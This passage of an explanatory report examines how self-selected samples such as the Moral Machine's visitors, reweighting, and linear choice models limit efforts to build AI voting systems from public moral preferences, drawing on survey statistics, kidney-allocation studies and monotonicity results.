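and A would have the higher average utility. Both accounts predict exactly the same choices, so repeating the question can't show which is right. To decide between them, a designer would need some other evidence of how much people care, or would have to assume that everyone's answers are equally noisy.

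## Who answered, and what reweighting can repair

Even perfect models of every Moral Machine visitor would show only what the visitors think. A designer who wants to present the result as the public's view has to know who the visitors were and how their views differ from other people's.

### Who used the website

The Moral Machine went viral, and anyone with an internet connection could take part in one of ten languages. *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians?* (Leventhal, 2018), a PBS NewsHour article, describes a map of participants with large gaps in Africa, South America, Asia and the Middle East. Edmond Awad, the study's lead author, acknowledged that the results don't represent everyone.

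After the dilemmas, visitors could answer optional questions about their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) reports that 463,675 people did so. That is about a fifth of the 2.3 million total participants reported in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025). Most respondents were under 30, and men outnumbered women. Kim, Kwon and colleagues describe the respondents' education levels as well distributed.

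More exact figures exist for a separate part of the website, the "Classic" mode. It showed three versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway railway car will kill five people unless someone acts in a way that kills one. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analyzed answers from 70,000 people who used this mode. About 20,000 of them filled in the optional survey:

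- 75% were men;
- 75% were younger than 32;
- 73% were college-educated;
- 36% were young, college-educated men.

They also leaned left, averaging 37 on a scale from 0 (progressive) to 100 (conservative), and were fairly secular, averaging 25 on a scale from 0 (nonreligious) to 100 (religious).

These percentages may not hold for the car dilemmas. The education figure already fits poorly with Kim, Kwon and colleagues' description. In both modes, the survey covers only visitors who were willing to answer extra questions, and they may have differed from those who weren't.

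In their 2018 paper on the car dilemmas, Awad and colleagues reweighted answers by demographic traits as a check and counted the result as one sign that the data were reliable. But they warned policymakers not to treat the data as conclusive evidence of what societies prefer.

Participation also varied by country. Only 42 countries had at least 200 people who completed all three trolley problems, and many participants came from Europe and the Americas. The 2017 voting system counted every visitor once, so countries with more visitors had more influence. Giving each country one vote, as in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, removes that imbalance, but then a small group can determine a country's vote. With one session each, 77 visitors could meet that study's minimum of 1,000 dilemmas.

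### Why a million visitors may be no better than ten people

In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an exact formula for the error of a sample average:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ.

Here N is the size of the population and n is the number of people who answered. σ is the standard deviation of the answers in the whole population, which is 0.5 for a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly. ρ is the correlation, across the population, between taking part and answering yes. If people who would say yes and people who would say no are equally likely to take part, ρ is close to zero.

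Suppose that the 1,303,778 voters in the 2017 dataset are meant to represent 5 billion people, who are evenly split on some question. Nobody has measured ρ for the Moral Machine, so the value of 0.005 used here is an assumption. The error is then

0.005 × 61.9 × 0.5 = 0.155.

The website would report 65.5% support for something that half the population supports. The usual margin of error, which assumes random sampling, would be less than 0.1 percentage points.

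The effective sample size is the size of a simple random sample that would have the same expected error. It is approximately

n/(N − n) × 1/ρ²,

which comes to about 10. On this assumption, 1.3 million visitors give as accurate an estimate as ten people chosen at random.

A correlation of 0.005 is not negligible when only one person in about 3,800 took part, because ρ would be just 0.016 even if every participant supported the proposal. It is easier to judge whether a value of ρ is plausible by working out how much more likely supporters would have to be than opponents to take part.

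| Assumed ρ | Error on an evenly split question | Effective sample size | Supporters' chance of taking part, relative to opponents' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.3 points | about 26,000 | 1.01 times |
| 0.001 | 3.1 points | about 260 | 1.13 times |
| 0.003 | 9.3 points | about 29 | 1.46 times |
| 0.005 | 15.5 points | about 10 | 1.90 times |

For a random sample from 5 billion people, ρ would typically be around 0.000014.

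So an error of 15 points requires supporters to be almost twice as likely to visit as opponents. Age and sex alone probably wouldn't produce that large a difference. Suppose 55% of men and 45% of women support a proposal, and three-quarters of the visitors are men. Then 52.5% of visitors would support it, compared with 50% of the population. A much larger error would require a closer link between people's moral views and whatever attracts them to a website about fatal crashes. For example, people who are comfortable comparing numbers of lives might enjoy the dilemmas, while people who find this offensive might close the page.

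Elections allow ρ to be measured, because the result shows what all the voters chose. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) examined a survey of 60,000 Americans around the 2024 presidential election. Among voters, the average ρ for supporting Donald Trump was −0.0030, compared with the −0.0045 Meng found for 2016. The negative sign means that Trump's voters were less likely to take part. The survey reached between 0.02% and 0.06% of voters in each state, and the Moral Machine reached 0.026% of the assumed 5 billion, so the values of ρ are roughly comparable. An assumed ρ of 0.005 is therefore somewhat high but not absurd.

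However, ρ can differ between questions in the same survey. It averaged −0.0044 for Trump and close to zero for Kamala Harris before Chooi adjusted for turnout. The Moral Machine's visitors could likewise have typical views about pets and very unusual views about obeying traffic signals.

Attracting more visitors lowers (N − n)/n, but this reduces the error only if ρ stays the same. If supporters remain 1.9 times as likely to take part as opponents, ρ rises with the sample size, and supporters will make up about 65.5% of the visitors whether the website attracts a thousand people or ten million.

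For the same reason, the same ρ can mean different things in different samples. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues, 2026) also uses 0.005 in an example, but with 3 million respondents from a population of 300 million, which gives an effective sample size of about 400. If the population is evenly split, a ρ of 0.005 in this 1% sample means that supporters are only about 10% more likely than opponents to take part.

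### Large surveys that got vaccination wrong

Researchers had a rare chance to measure this kind of error in surveys about COVID-19 vaccination, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) kept a count of the doses given. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared that count with three online surveys that asked American adults whether they had received a first dose.

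| Survey | Typical number of responses | How it found people | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Invitations to active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per round | Texts and emails to randomly selected households | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 per round | A panel recruited by mail from a random sample of addresses | 4.2 points |

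The smallest survey was the most accurate. In April 2021, the Facebook survey's effective sample size was below 10, as in the assumed Moral Machine case. Its tiny margin of error would have made anyone who relied on it very confident in the wrong answer.

Small surveys aren't automatically more accurate. Two of the three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the official figure. Axios-Ipsos was probably more accurate because of how it recruited respondents. Ipsos, the polling company, gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had no internet at home. These people made up only about 1% of respondents in one round, but removing them raised the estimated vaccination rate by half a percentage point, further from the truth.

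A biased sample can still rank places fairly accurately, but it doesn't always, which matters to researchers who compare countries using Moral Machine data. In March 2021, the two large surveys' rankings of US states by vaccination rate barely agreed with the CDC's, but the agreement was much better by May.

These errors include any false or mistaken answers as well as the effects of who responded. Vaccination was also politically charged, and views on it may have been unusually closely tied to people's willingness to answer surveys. The case shows that errors this large occur in practice, but the size of the Moral Machine's own error is unknown.

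### How post-stratification works

If a sample has too many young men, a researcher can count each of them for less. Post-stratification does this in four steps:

1. Divide the respondents into groups by their recorded traits, such as age and sex.
2. Look up each group's share of the population, usually in a census.
3. Calculate the average answer in each group.
4. Average the groups' answers, using their shares of the population instead of their shares of the sample.

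This is equivalent to weighting each respondent by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. The designer of a voting system could use these weights when averaging the individual moral models.

In the following invented example, the question is whether a car should swerve and kill one person to save two. As in the Classic mode, 75% of the visitors are men and 75% are young.

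| Group | Share of visitors | Share of population | Weight per visitor | Visitors who would swerve | Everyone in the group who would swerve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young men | 55% | 15% | 0.27 | 80% | 67% |
| Young women | 20% | 15% | 0.75 | 70% | 54% |
| Older men | 20% | 35% | 1.75 | 60% | 43% |
| Older women | 5% | 35% | 7 | 50% | 33% |

Without weights, 72.5% of visitors would swerve. Post-stratification lowers this to 61%, because it gives more weight to the older groups, who are less willing to swerve.

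The true figure for the population is 45%. In this example, people who would swerve are twice as likely to visit the website as people of the same age and sex who wouldn't swerve. The weights correct the mix of groups but not the selection within each group. An older woman who plays the game counts seven times, but she stands in for older women who would never have played it and who have different views.

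No one could detect the problem from the visitors' data, because the table's first five columns would be the same if visitors were typical of their groups, and 61% would then be the right answer.

This kind of adjustment assumes what Kawano and colleagues call transportability: among people with the same recorded traits, those in the sample give the same distribution of answers as those outside it would. Other methods model each person's chance of joining the sample and give more weight to people who were unlikely to join. "Doubly robust" methods combine the two approaches and work if either the model of answers or the model of participation is right. But both models use only recorded traits, so combining them doesn't remove the bias that arises if moral views affect participation among people with the same traits.

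The vaccine surveys show how much error can remain after weighting. In one round of the Census survey, only 14% of respondents had no education beyond high school, compared with 39% of American adults. Weighting raised the figure to 39% and also adjusted for race, age and sex, but the survey still overestimated vaccination by more than 10 percentage points in late May.

Bradley and colleagues also replaced the weights in one round of the Axios-Ipsos data with ones based only on age and gender, two traits that the Facebook survey used. The result was 2 points too high, while the Facebook survey was 11 points too high in the same period. Differences in weighting therefore can't explain most of the gap between the two surveys.

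The 2024 election survey had a similar problem. Its organizers selected respondents to resemble American adults on traits such as gender and race, but the sample had too few Trump voters. The bias disappeared when the organizers added weights based on how people had voted. They could do this only after the election, and moral dilemmas have no official result to base weights on.

*Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025), a review of methods for election polls, reaches a similar conclusion. It cites a comparison in which weighting reduced bias in some cases but didn't eliminate it. The review adds that adjustments can account for most of the selection if the researcher has recorded traits that strongly predict it.

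### Which traits would help

The traits the Moral Machine recorded about its visitors don't seem to predict their answers very strongly. Kim, Kwon and colleagues compared pairs of contrasting groups, such as older and younger or very religious and nonreligious people, on nine dimensions. On each dimension, the average preference had the same direction in every group. Age and sex made the most difference, while conservatives and progressives gave similar answers.

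If every group leans the same way on a question, their average will too, whatever weight each group receives. So reweighting by any one of these traits would probably change the strength of the visitors' average preferences but wouldn't reverse them. Reweighting by combinations of traits might reverse some, since older, very religious women could have the opposite preference even if older people as a whole and religious people as a whole don't.

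This is reassuring about the shortage of women and older people, but it doesn't show that the visitors are typical, because every group in the comparison consists of people who chose to visit the website. If the people who stayed away share some moral view, it could be missing from every group.

A designer could record more relevant traits by asking visitors whether they enjoy moral puzzles, or whether they think it is wrong to compare the value of lives. But post-stratification also requires knowing how common each trait is in the population, and no census asks about either. The vaccine researchers had this problem with political partisanship, which may have been related both to vaccination and to answering surveys. US census agencies are not allowed to ask about it, and there is no undisputed figure for the whole population.

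Adding traits also divides the sample into smaller groups. Two sexes, five age bands, four levels of education and four levels of income make 160 groups, and a few hundred visitors from a country would leave many of them empty. A common solution is multilevel regression and post-stratification, which estimates each group's answer with a hierarchical model and then weights the estimates by population. It uses data from larger groups to estimate small ones, so an unusual group with few visitors gets an estimate close to the average, just as an individual dissenter does.

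Large weights also make the result less precise. In the example, the uneven weights reduce the effective sample size to about 31% of the actual number of visitors, even if there is no bias. This hardly matters with 1.3 million visitors. But in a country with 100 visitors, the sample would be only as precise as about 31 equally weighted people, and five older women would have 35% of the influence.

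Only visitors who filled in the survey can receive these weights, so using the weights would mean either discarding roughly four in five participants or guessing their traits.

### Other samples and similar dilemmas

Self-selection would be less of a concern if people recruited in other ways gave the same answers. The best test would be to ask a random sample in each country the Moral Machine's own questions. In their 2020 paper on the trolley problem, Awad and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had tried to collect moral preferences from nationally representative samples in 42 countries.

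The trolley problem allows a partial test. In the "Switch" version, someone diverts the railway car onto a track where it kills one person. In "Loop," that person's body stops the car, and in "Footbridge," someone has to push a large man into its path. On the website, average approval across countries was 81% for Switch, 72% for Loop and 51% for Footbridge, and the order was the same in every country. In an earlier survey with random samples of 1,000 people, approval was also higher for Switch than for Loop in the United States, China and Russia. In both studies, Chinese participants approved less than Americans did.

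The order of the three cases and this difference between countries therefore don't seem to depend on the website's unusual visitors, but the percentages might. Awad and colleagues note that the makeup of their sample could explain the high approval for Footbridge. If a vote is decided by majority, even a very small bias could change the result when approval is at 51%.

*Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues, 2022) compiled 13 studies of car dilemmas, including two based on the Moral Machine. In ten of the other eleven, people mainly wanted to save the greater number, though in two of those ten they favored pedestrians when few lives or equal numbers were at stake. The exception was a survey of 580 people in China, who had no clear preference between saving more people and saving the car's occupants. Most of the studies had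 fewer than 2,000 participants, and two list 189 German participants each, so they may have used the same people.

In one of the larger projects, designed to replicate the Moral Machine, Frank and colleagues (2019) collected more than 12,000 decisions from people in the United States and Denmark (*Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*). According to Takaguchi and colleagues' summary, participants saved a pedestrian if the car held only one or two people, and otherwise saved the greater number.

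Takaguchi and colleagues also surveyed 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan through websites that pay people for online tasks. They asked which kind of self-driving car people would want to buy. Most British respondents chose cars that would save the most lives or protect their families, while the Japanese respondents preferred cars that save pedestrians. The Moral Machine also found a stronger preference for saving pedestrians in its "Eastern" group of countries.

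This agreement is some evidence that the preference for saving more lives isn't just a product of who visited the Moral Machine, because people who take surveys for money have a different reason to participate. But both groups are internet users who chose to take part, and a bias they share wouldn't show up in the comparison.

Results can differ because of the question as well as the sample. Bigman and Gray found far more support for treating people equally than the Moral Machine did, but they also asked a different question. Paulo and colleagues show how much the options can matter. They asked about dilemmas involving age, sex and status, and offered a third option that ignored personal characteristics. Under this option, the car would choose at random, alternate between the two outcomes, or stay on course. People mostly preferred to ignore personal characteristics, and staying on course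 was the most attractive way of doing so. To separate the effects of the sample and the question, a researcher would have to give both samples both versions of the question.

### Better individual models of a more unusual group

Because most people give few answers, researchers may be tempted to keep only the most active respondents. One study from August 2026 kept only people who had given between 100 and 500 responses. With that many answers, a researcher can estimate a person's weights much more reliably and still hold some answers back to test the predictions.

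On the Moral Machine, though, 100 answers would take about eight sessions. Voters in the 2017 dataset gave 14 answers on average, so at most 14% of them can have given 100 or more. The real share must be much smaller, because that limit assumes everyone else gave none. People who return for eight sessions are probably less typical of the public than people who try it once.

An invented example shows how more accurate models can give a worse result. Suppose 45% of the public supports a proposal, along with 48% of all visitors and 58% of frequent visitors. Models of visitors overall are wrong 25% of the time, and models of frequent visitors only 10% of the time. In each group, the error rate is the same for supporters and opponents. The predicted votes would then show 49% support among all visitors and 56% among frequent ones, so a majority vote using the more accurate models would approve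 a proposal that most of the public opposes.

Reweighting can't undo this filter. It could give more weight to the older women among the frequent visitors, but it couldn't represent people who found the dilemmas boring or upsetting, because none of them remain in the sample.

A researcher could check how much the filter matters by comparing frequent visitors' first thirteen answers with those of people who completed only one session. If the answers were similar, the filter would probably add little bias. The comparison couldn't show how either group differs from people who never visited.

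### Recruiting people instead

Researchers can also choose and pay their participants. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) did this in two ways in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a study of which chatbot responses people prefer. They faced the same choice between a typical sample and many answers per person, though their questions weren't life-and-death dilemmas.

The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India for a survey. Each country's sample matched its population by age, gender, education and region, and the United States sample also matched by race. Each person saw 20 of 60 prompts and chose the best of four responses to each.

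Community Alignment, a larger dataset, comes from 3,603 people who were hired through a data-labeling company and paid $28 to $90 an hour. These workers had to pass a training phase and attention tests.

| | Participants | How they came to take part | Answers per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine (2017 dataset) | 1,303,778 | Found a public website | 14 on average |
| Zhang and colleagues' survey | 15,000 | Recruited to match five countries | 20 |
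| Community Alignment | 3,603 | Hired to compare responses | 67 (median) |

Community Alignment has 67 comparisons per person, which makes it much better suited to modeling individuals than the Moral Machine. The median in PRISM, an earlier dataset from 1,500 people, was 19. But people who do this work for many hours aren't a cross-section of their countries. Zhang and colleagues created a subset of 2,215 participants balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but avoided calling it representative because they had matched it on fewer traits than they used for their survey.

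Balance also depends on which countries a project includes. PRISM's balanced samples covered only the United States and the UK. *PLURAL* (2026), which describes a newer dataset from several countries, criticizes PRISM for leaning heavily toward the West.

Even the 15,000-person survey is representative only in the traits used for matching. YouGov also supplied the respondents for the 2024 election survey, which matched the population on similar traits and still had too few Trump voters. Paying people probably weakens one source of selection, because they no longer have to find crash dilemmas entertaining to take part, but those who accept the money may still have atypical moral views.

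A smaller random sample could be a better use of the same effort. If 1,000 randomly selected people each answered 67 comparisons, they would give 67,000 answers, less than 0.4% of the Moral Machine's 2017 total. The margin of error for a yes-or-no question would be about 3 percentage points if everyone responded.

In practice, many would decline. Suppose the researchers invited 2,000 people and half of them answered. About 65% of supporters but only 35% of opponents would have to respond to make the result 15 points too high on an evenly split question. On a public website, the same error would occur if only about 3.4 supporters and 1.8 opponents out of every 10,000 people answered. A small difference in curiosity might produce the gap on the website, but it is much less likely to produce the gap in the invited sample when the researchers pay people and send reminders.

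The two kinds of data could also be combined by asking a random sample a few dozen of the questions that the website's visitors answered. Any difference that remained after weighting would be a direct estimate of the selection bias on those questions. Chooi tried a similar correction for elections, using the average ρ from 2016 to adjust the 2024 survey. The typical error in Trump's share of the vote in each state fell from 13 points to 5 because the bias was similar in both elections. With moral dilemmas, a designer would have to assume that the bias on the shared questions also applies to the others, which is risky because the 2024 survey had such different biases for Trump and Harris.

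## Dilemmas unlike any that were asked

Even a perfect random sample of the public answers only the questions researchers ask, but a voting system is meant to decide cases they didn't ask about. A case can be new in three ways. It may combine familiar features in a way no question did. It may have a familiar feature at a value outside the tested range. Or it may depend on a feature no question mentioned.

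In the survey for *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), researchers made eight fictional patients out of three attributes, including alcohol consumption and whether the patient had skin cancer, and each participant judged all 28 possible pairs. A system that only had to choose among those eight patients could look up a person's answer instead of predicting it. But it would have to extrapolate to a patient who drank more than any of the eight, and it would have no data on how people judge heart disease.

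Few surveys can cover every pair of patients. Six features with ten possible values each make a million possible patients and about 500 billion pairs, so a model has to predict the votes on nearly all of them.

### Eleven cats and one person

The Moral Machine put at most five characters on each side, so nobody had to choose between one person and more than five cats. Suppose that a visitor's fitted weights are 1.0 for a person and 0.1 for a cat, and that nothing else differs between the outcomes. The 2017 voting system multiplies each weight by the number of characters, so eleven cats total 1.1 and a car with these weights would spare them over one person. This result comes from the assumption that every extra cat adds the same amount.

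A different model could fit the visitor's answers about as well. Let the value of n cats be

0.9n / (n + 8).

The first cat is still worth 0.1, but each further cat adds less and the total never reaches 0.9, so no number of cats can outweigh a person.

| Cats against one person | Chance of sparing the person, linear model | Chance of sparing the person, leveling-off model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 82% |
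| 5 | 69% | 74% |
| 11 | 46% | 68% |
| 30 | 2% | 61% |

Within the tested range, the models never differ by more than 5 percentage points. Telling them apart reliably would take roughly 600 answers to the question about five cats, which is more than one visitor can provide, though all the visitors together could. Even a perfect curve for one to five cats wouldn't show whether the combined value of more cats keeps rising past that of a person.

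Some dilemmas outside the tested range are realistic. If a bus with forty passengers might hit three pedestrians, for example, the linear model multiplies the weight on one passenger by forty, even though no question had more than five passengers. A few direct questions about extreme cases would help more than thousands of ordinary ones. The designer could also have the system detect values outside the tested range and fall back on another rule.

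### New combinations and the mix of questions

A linear model assumes that a feature has the same weight whatever the values of the other features. If features interact, the fitted weight is an average over the questions that were asked, and a different mix of questions would give a different weight.

Political scientists have measured how large this effect can be in conjoint surveys, which ask people to choose between two hypothetical profiles with randomly selected attributes. In *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022) reanalyzed an experiment in which 1,583 Americans each judged ten pairs of political candidates. The candidates had 13 attributes, and every value of an attribute was equally likely. Among candidates for Congress, being a woman lowered the chance of being chosen by only 0.09 percentage points on average.

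That mix included many candidates of a kind rare in real politics. Two-thirds of the fictional Republicans were neutral or pro-choice on abortion, compared with 3 of the 296 Republicans then in Congress. When de la Cuesta and colleagues used the attributes of actual members instead, being a woman lowered a Republican's chance by 1.98 points and raised a Democrat's by 5.69. These figures come from simulations based on a model of the original answers. Reweighting the answers directly gave effects in the same directions, but with much less certainty.

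The mix of attributes hardly mattered for presidential candidates, because gender interacted little with the other attributes. An unrealistic mix therefore does harm only when attributes interact. Researchers seldom know in advance whether attributes will interact, yet 88% of the conjoint studies in a review of political science journals made every value of an attribute equally likely.

The Moral Machine's designers also chose its mix of dilemmas to test six contrasts, not to match real crashes. For example, a car will seldom have to choose between hitting a group of athletes and hitting a group of large people.

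The mix can decide a vote, as in this invented example about who gets a kidney. Someone cares about extra years of life only if neither patient has dependents. If the only difference is that one patient would gain ten more years, this person chooses that patient 90% of the time when neither has dependents and 50% of the time when both do. If the only difference is that one patient has waited five years longer, the person chooses that patient 60% of the time, which gives the longer wait a weight of 0.25. In the new case, one patient would gain ten more years and the other has waited five years longer.

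| Share of survey pairs in which both patients have dependents | Chose the extra ten years | Fitted weight on ten years | Predicted vote in the new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 0.52 | More years of life |
| 90% | 54% | 0.10 | Longer wait |

The person would favor more years of life if neither patient had dependents, and the longer wait if both did. The linear model can't represent this because it uses only the difference between the patients. The difference in dependents is zero in both cases. The survey in the first row leads to wrong predictions whenever both patients have dependents, and the survey in the second row leads to wrong predictions whenever neither does.

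De la Cuesta and colleagues recommend drawing the profiles from the population the researcher cares about. In a voting system, this would make errors less frequent by fitting the model to the most common cases, but the model would still make the same prediction for both kinds of pair. Correcting that requires a model that lets the features interact.

### What linear models miss

The Moral Machine data contain many interactions between features. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) compared simple choice models, which add up the values of the characters, with neural networks, which can combine features more flexibly. The networks predicted visitors' decisions clearly better. The researchers also expanded a choice model with two moral principles that might explain part of the gap.

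A follow-up, *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), compares a choice model with a neural network. In one dilemma with 2,541 answers, 30% of people chose a particular outcome. The choice model predicted 70%, so it got the majority wrong, while the network predicted 27%. The researchers used the network to find what the choice model was missing, then added six features to the choice model. The resulting model was about as accurate as the network, and a person could still read its weights.

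Directly giving the network the added information helped when there was little data but made no apparent difference when there was a lot, probably because the network had then learned those patterns by itself. The patterns were at least as complex as interactions among twenty variables, which nobody could learn from one visitor's thirteen answers. These models describe how visitors answer on average. To use them to predict individual votes, a designer would have to assume that features interact in the same way for everyone.

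A richer model can also predict poorly in new settings. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* cites a case in which models trained on medical images relied on information specific to the hospitals in the training data. A network that predicts Moral Machine answers well could likewise rely on patterns in how the website constructed its dilemmas.

Interviews show more directly how individuals reason. Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation, and 10 of them used thresholds or other nonlinear rules for some features. One participant treated dependents as "more binary," reasoning that even one child who loses a parent suffers enormously. Several counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years. The interviewer had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

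Others ranked the features. One looked first at years of life gained and considered dependents only if the years were close. A linear model can match this rule within a limited range by giving years of life a large weight, but enough dependents would outweigh any number of years, as the eleven cats outweigh the person. Another participant said that waiting time mattered more in one comparison than in another because the patients were more alike in other ways, so the weight on waiting time depended on the other features.

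The interviews also give linear models some support. After the comparisons, participants rated five descriptions of decision strategies, and many said that adding up weighted features matched their own thinking best. They could say which features mattered more, but not by how much.

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that allows for such rules. It transforms each feature, for instance by applying a threshold or giving less credit to each additional unit, then adds up the results. How it transforms one feature can depend on another. The researchers fitted the model to each participant's answers in two kidney studies and tested it on the 30% they had held back.

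| Model | 15 people, first study | 40 people, second study | Simulated people who used rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transform, then add | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Linear (logistic) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For real people, the new model was hardly more accurate than the linear one, but the rules it fitted were quite different. In its rule for one participant, going from no dependents to one mattered much more than going from one to two, and years of life mattered only if the patient had no dependents. The new model correctly predicted 78% of this person's held-back answers, and the linear model 76%.

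This small gap shouldn't reassure a designer, because the held-back questions resembled the others. Suppose someone gives a patient with dependents a bonus of 1, however many they have, and answers questions about patients with none, one or two. A linear model fitted to these answers would value each dependent at about 0.5. If one patient has six dependents and another has one, the model gives a 99% chance that the person favors the first, although the person values both equally.

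### Features that no question mentioned

Leaving a feature out of a model has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. If two outcomes differ only in that feature, the model scores them equally, however much people care about the difference. The Moral Machine's dilemmas left out both uncertainty and degrees of injury.

A designer might handle uncertainty by multiplying each weight by a probability, so that a 50% chance of death counts as half a death. That is a moral assumption, and people's answers don't always fit it. In the experiments for *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), participants programmed their own self-driving car either to hit five pedestrians or to swerve into a wall and endanger themselves. Most chose the wall. In the first experiment, with 94 participants, the chance of serious injury was the same for everyone in the dilemma and ranged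 from 10% to 90%.

If people multiplied values by probabilities, a higher shared risk would widen the score gap in favor of the pedestrians. The random utility model would then predict that more people choose the wall as the risk rises, but slightly fewer did. This may be because people tolerate a small risk to themselves but not a large one, even if the pedestrians' risk grows equally. The participants imagined being in the car, so people judging strangers might answer differently.

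A second experiment, with 276 people, varied the driver's risk and the pedestrians' risk separately. People were more willing to swerve when the driver's risk was low or the pedestrians' risk was high, and the effect of each risk depended on the other. So a model with both risks as features would still need an interaction between them.

In *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, Yeo asked about risks to strangers. A captain can either rescue 45 of 50 people for certain or attempt a rescue with a 90% chance of saving all 50 and a 10% chance of saving nobody. The expected number of survivors is 45 either way, so a model that multiplies lives by probabilities would rate the options equally. Some participants agreed that either choice was permissible, but many thought the captain must take the gamble. Others thought the captain must choose the certain rescue, which was the least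 popular view both here and in a similar case about poison gas. The exact shares are uncertain because about half of the 400 participants failed an attention check, leaving 201 usable answers. But the disagreement is a problem for any system that applies one rule about risk to every voter.

Everyday driving also raises questions that can't be answered by asking people to choose between certain deaths. In *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) ask whether a car should only minimize the chance of an accident or also consider how severe it would be. In a representative survey in Germany, Krügel and colleagues found that people wanted a car to do more than avoid collisions, and would accept some risk to themselves to benefit other road users.

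Responsibility is harder to add than risk because it has no obvious scale. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed would give lower priority to patients whose past behavior had contributed to their illness, and one stressed that it mattered whether the patient had known of the danger. Others objected to counting obesity against a patient if it had genetic or social causes. A profile that lists only the level of obesity omits the cause, which is what these participants care about. The Moral Machine recorded whether pedestrians were crossing illegally, but not whether someone had pushed them into the road or whether the car's owner had ignored a warning about the brakes.

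A broader objection is that the questions may leave out the variant that would change people's answers. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) notes that small changes to a scenario can shift average preferences. In the trolley problem, for example, far more of the Moral Machine's visitors approved of diverting the trolley than of pushing a man in front of it. A model that recorded only who lived and who died would treat these cases as identical. If the survey had asked only about diverting the trolley, its data would not have revealed the problem.

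In a doctoral thesis, Martin makes the related criticism that self-driving car dilemmas give participants access to only some of the relevant perspectives. Someone who judged a crash as an onlooker might judge it differently as a passenger or a pedestrian.

Lawmakers can't foresee every case either, and designers can add new variants as people think of them. But a judge who meets an unforeseen case can notice that it is unusual, whereas a linear model gives every case a score, with no sign that something important is missing. People would have to look for such cases before the system was used, and they could never be sure they had found them all.

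### When winning a comparison lowers a score

In many models, choosing one option over another can lower the chosen option's score, although people probably expect their choice to help it. Suppose a model has a single feature, the number of drinks a patient has each week, and its weight starts at zero. Someone gives the kidney to patient A, who has one drink a week, over patient B, who has two. With the logistic choice rule and a penalty of β²/2, the best-fitting weight is then −0.40. B's score falls from 0 to −0.80, and A's falls from 0 to −0.40. A was tied with patient C, who doesn't drink, but now ranks below C, whose score is still 0.

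The cause is the way the model learns from differences. If x is the chosen option and z the rejected one, a small learning step moves the weights in the direction x − z. The chosen option's own score therefore changes in proportion to

(x − z)·x.

In the example this is (1 − 2) × 1 = −1, so A's score goes down.

The fall may be what the person wanted, since someone who favors lighter drinkers may well favor a patient who doesn't drink at all. But the person might have chosen A for a reason the model doesn't record, such as a hunch that A would take better care of the kidney. Choosing A would then have moved C ahead of A for no good reason.

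Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) proved in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* that, under mild conditions, adding a comparison never shrinks the winner's lead over the loser. For linear models with a length penalty, this holds however many times the comparison is added. An answer therefore can't backfire in a choice between the same two options, but it can when one of them is compared with a third. They warn that people who understood this might misreport their preferences to get the result they wanted.

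A model can avoid the problem by giving each option its own score instead of calculating scores from shared features. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, proved that in a family of such models, an option's score never falls when it does better in comparisons. But these models learn nothing about options that nobody has compared, so they can't help with new dilemmas.

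*Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fix that combines the two approaches. It uses linear models that start from particular assumptions about the scores, called diffusion priors. The paper identifies conditions on the features under which these models can score new options and still guarantee that winning a comparison never lowers an option's score. The models were also more accurate in the paper's experiments, especially with little data. A designer would have to check whether a given list of moral features meets the conditions. Even if it does, predictions about new cases can still be wrong.

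### Wishes about the whole policy

Single comparisons cannot reveal some moral priorities, however many questions people answer. Suppose two groups of equal size need kidneys, and someone cares only that each group gets its proportional share. There are two kidneys, and each must go to a patient in one of the groups.

| | Second kidney to group 1 | Second kidney to group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **First kidney to group 1** | 2 and 0: not proportional | 1 and 1: proportional |
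| **First kidney to group 2** | 1 and 1: proportional | 0 and 2: not proportional |

If a survey asks only who should get one of the two kidneys, this person has no reason to favor either patient, because the right answer depends on who gets the other kidney. Flanigan and Si call such a priority inseparable and prove that a wish for proportionality can be perfectly inseparable in every pairwise comparison a survey asks.

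They prove the same for equal treatment. Suppose patients A and A′ belong to different groups and each is compared with patient B. Equal treatment requires that A gets the kidney over B if and only if A′ does. The person can't tell whether choosing A is fair without knowing what happens to A′.

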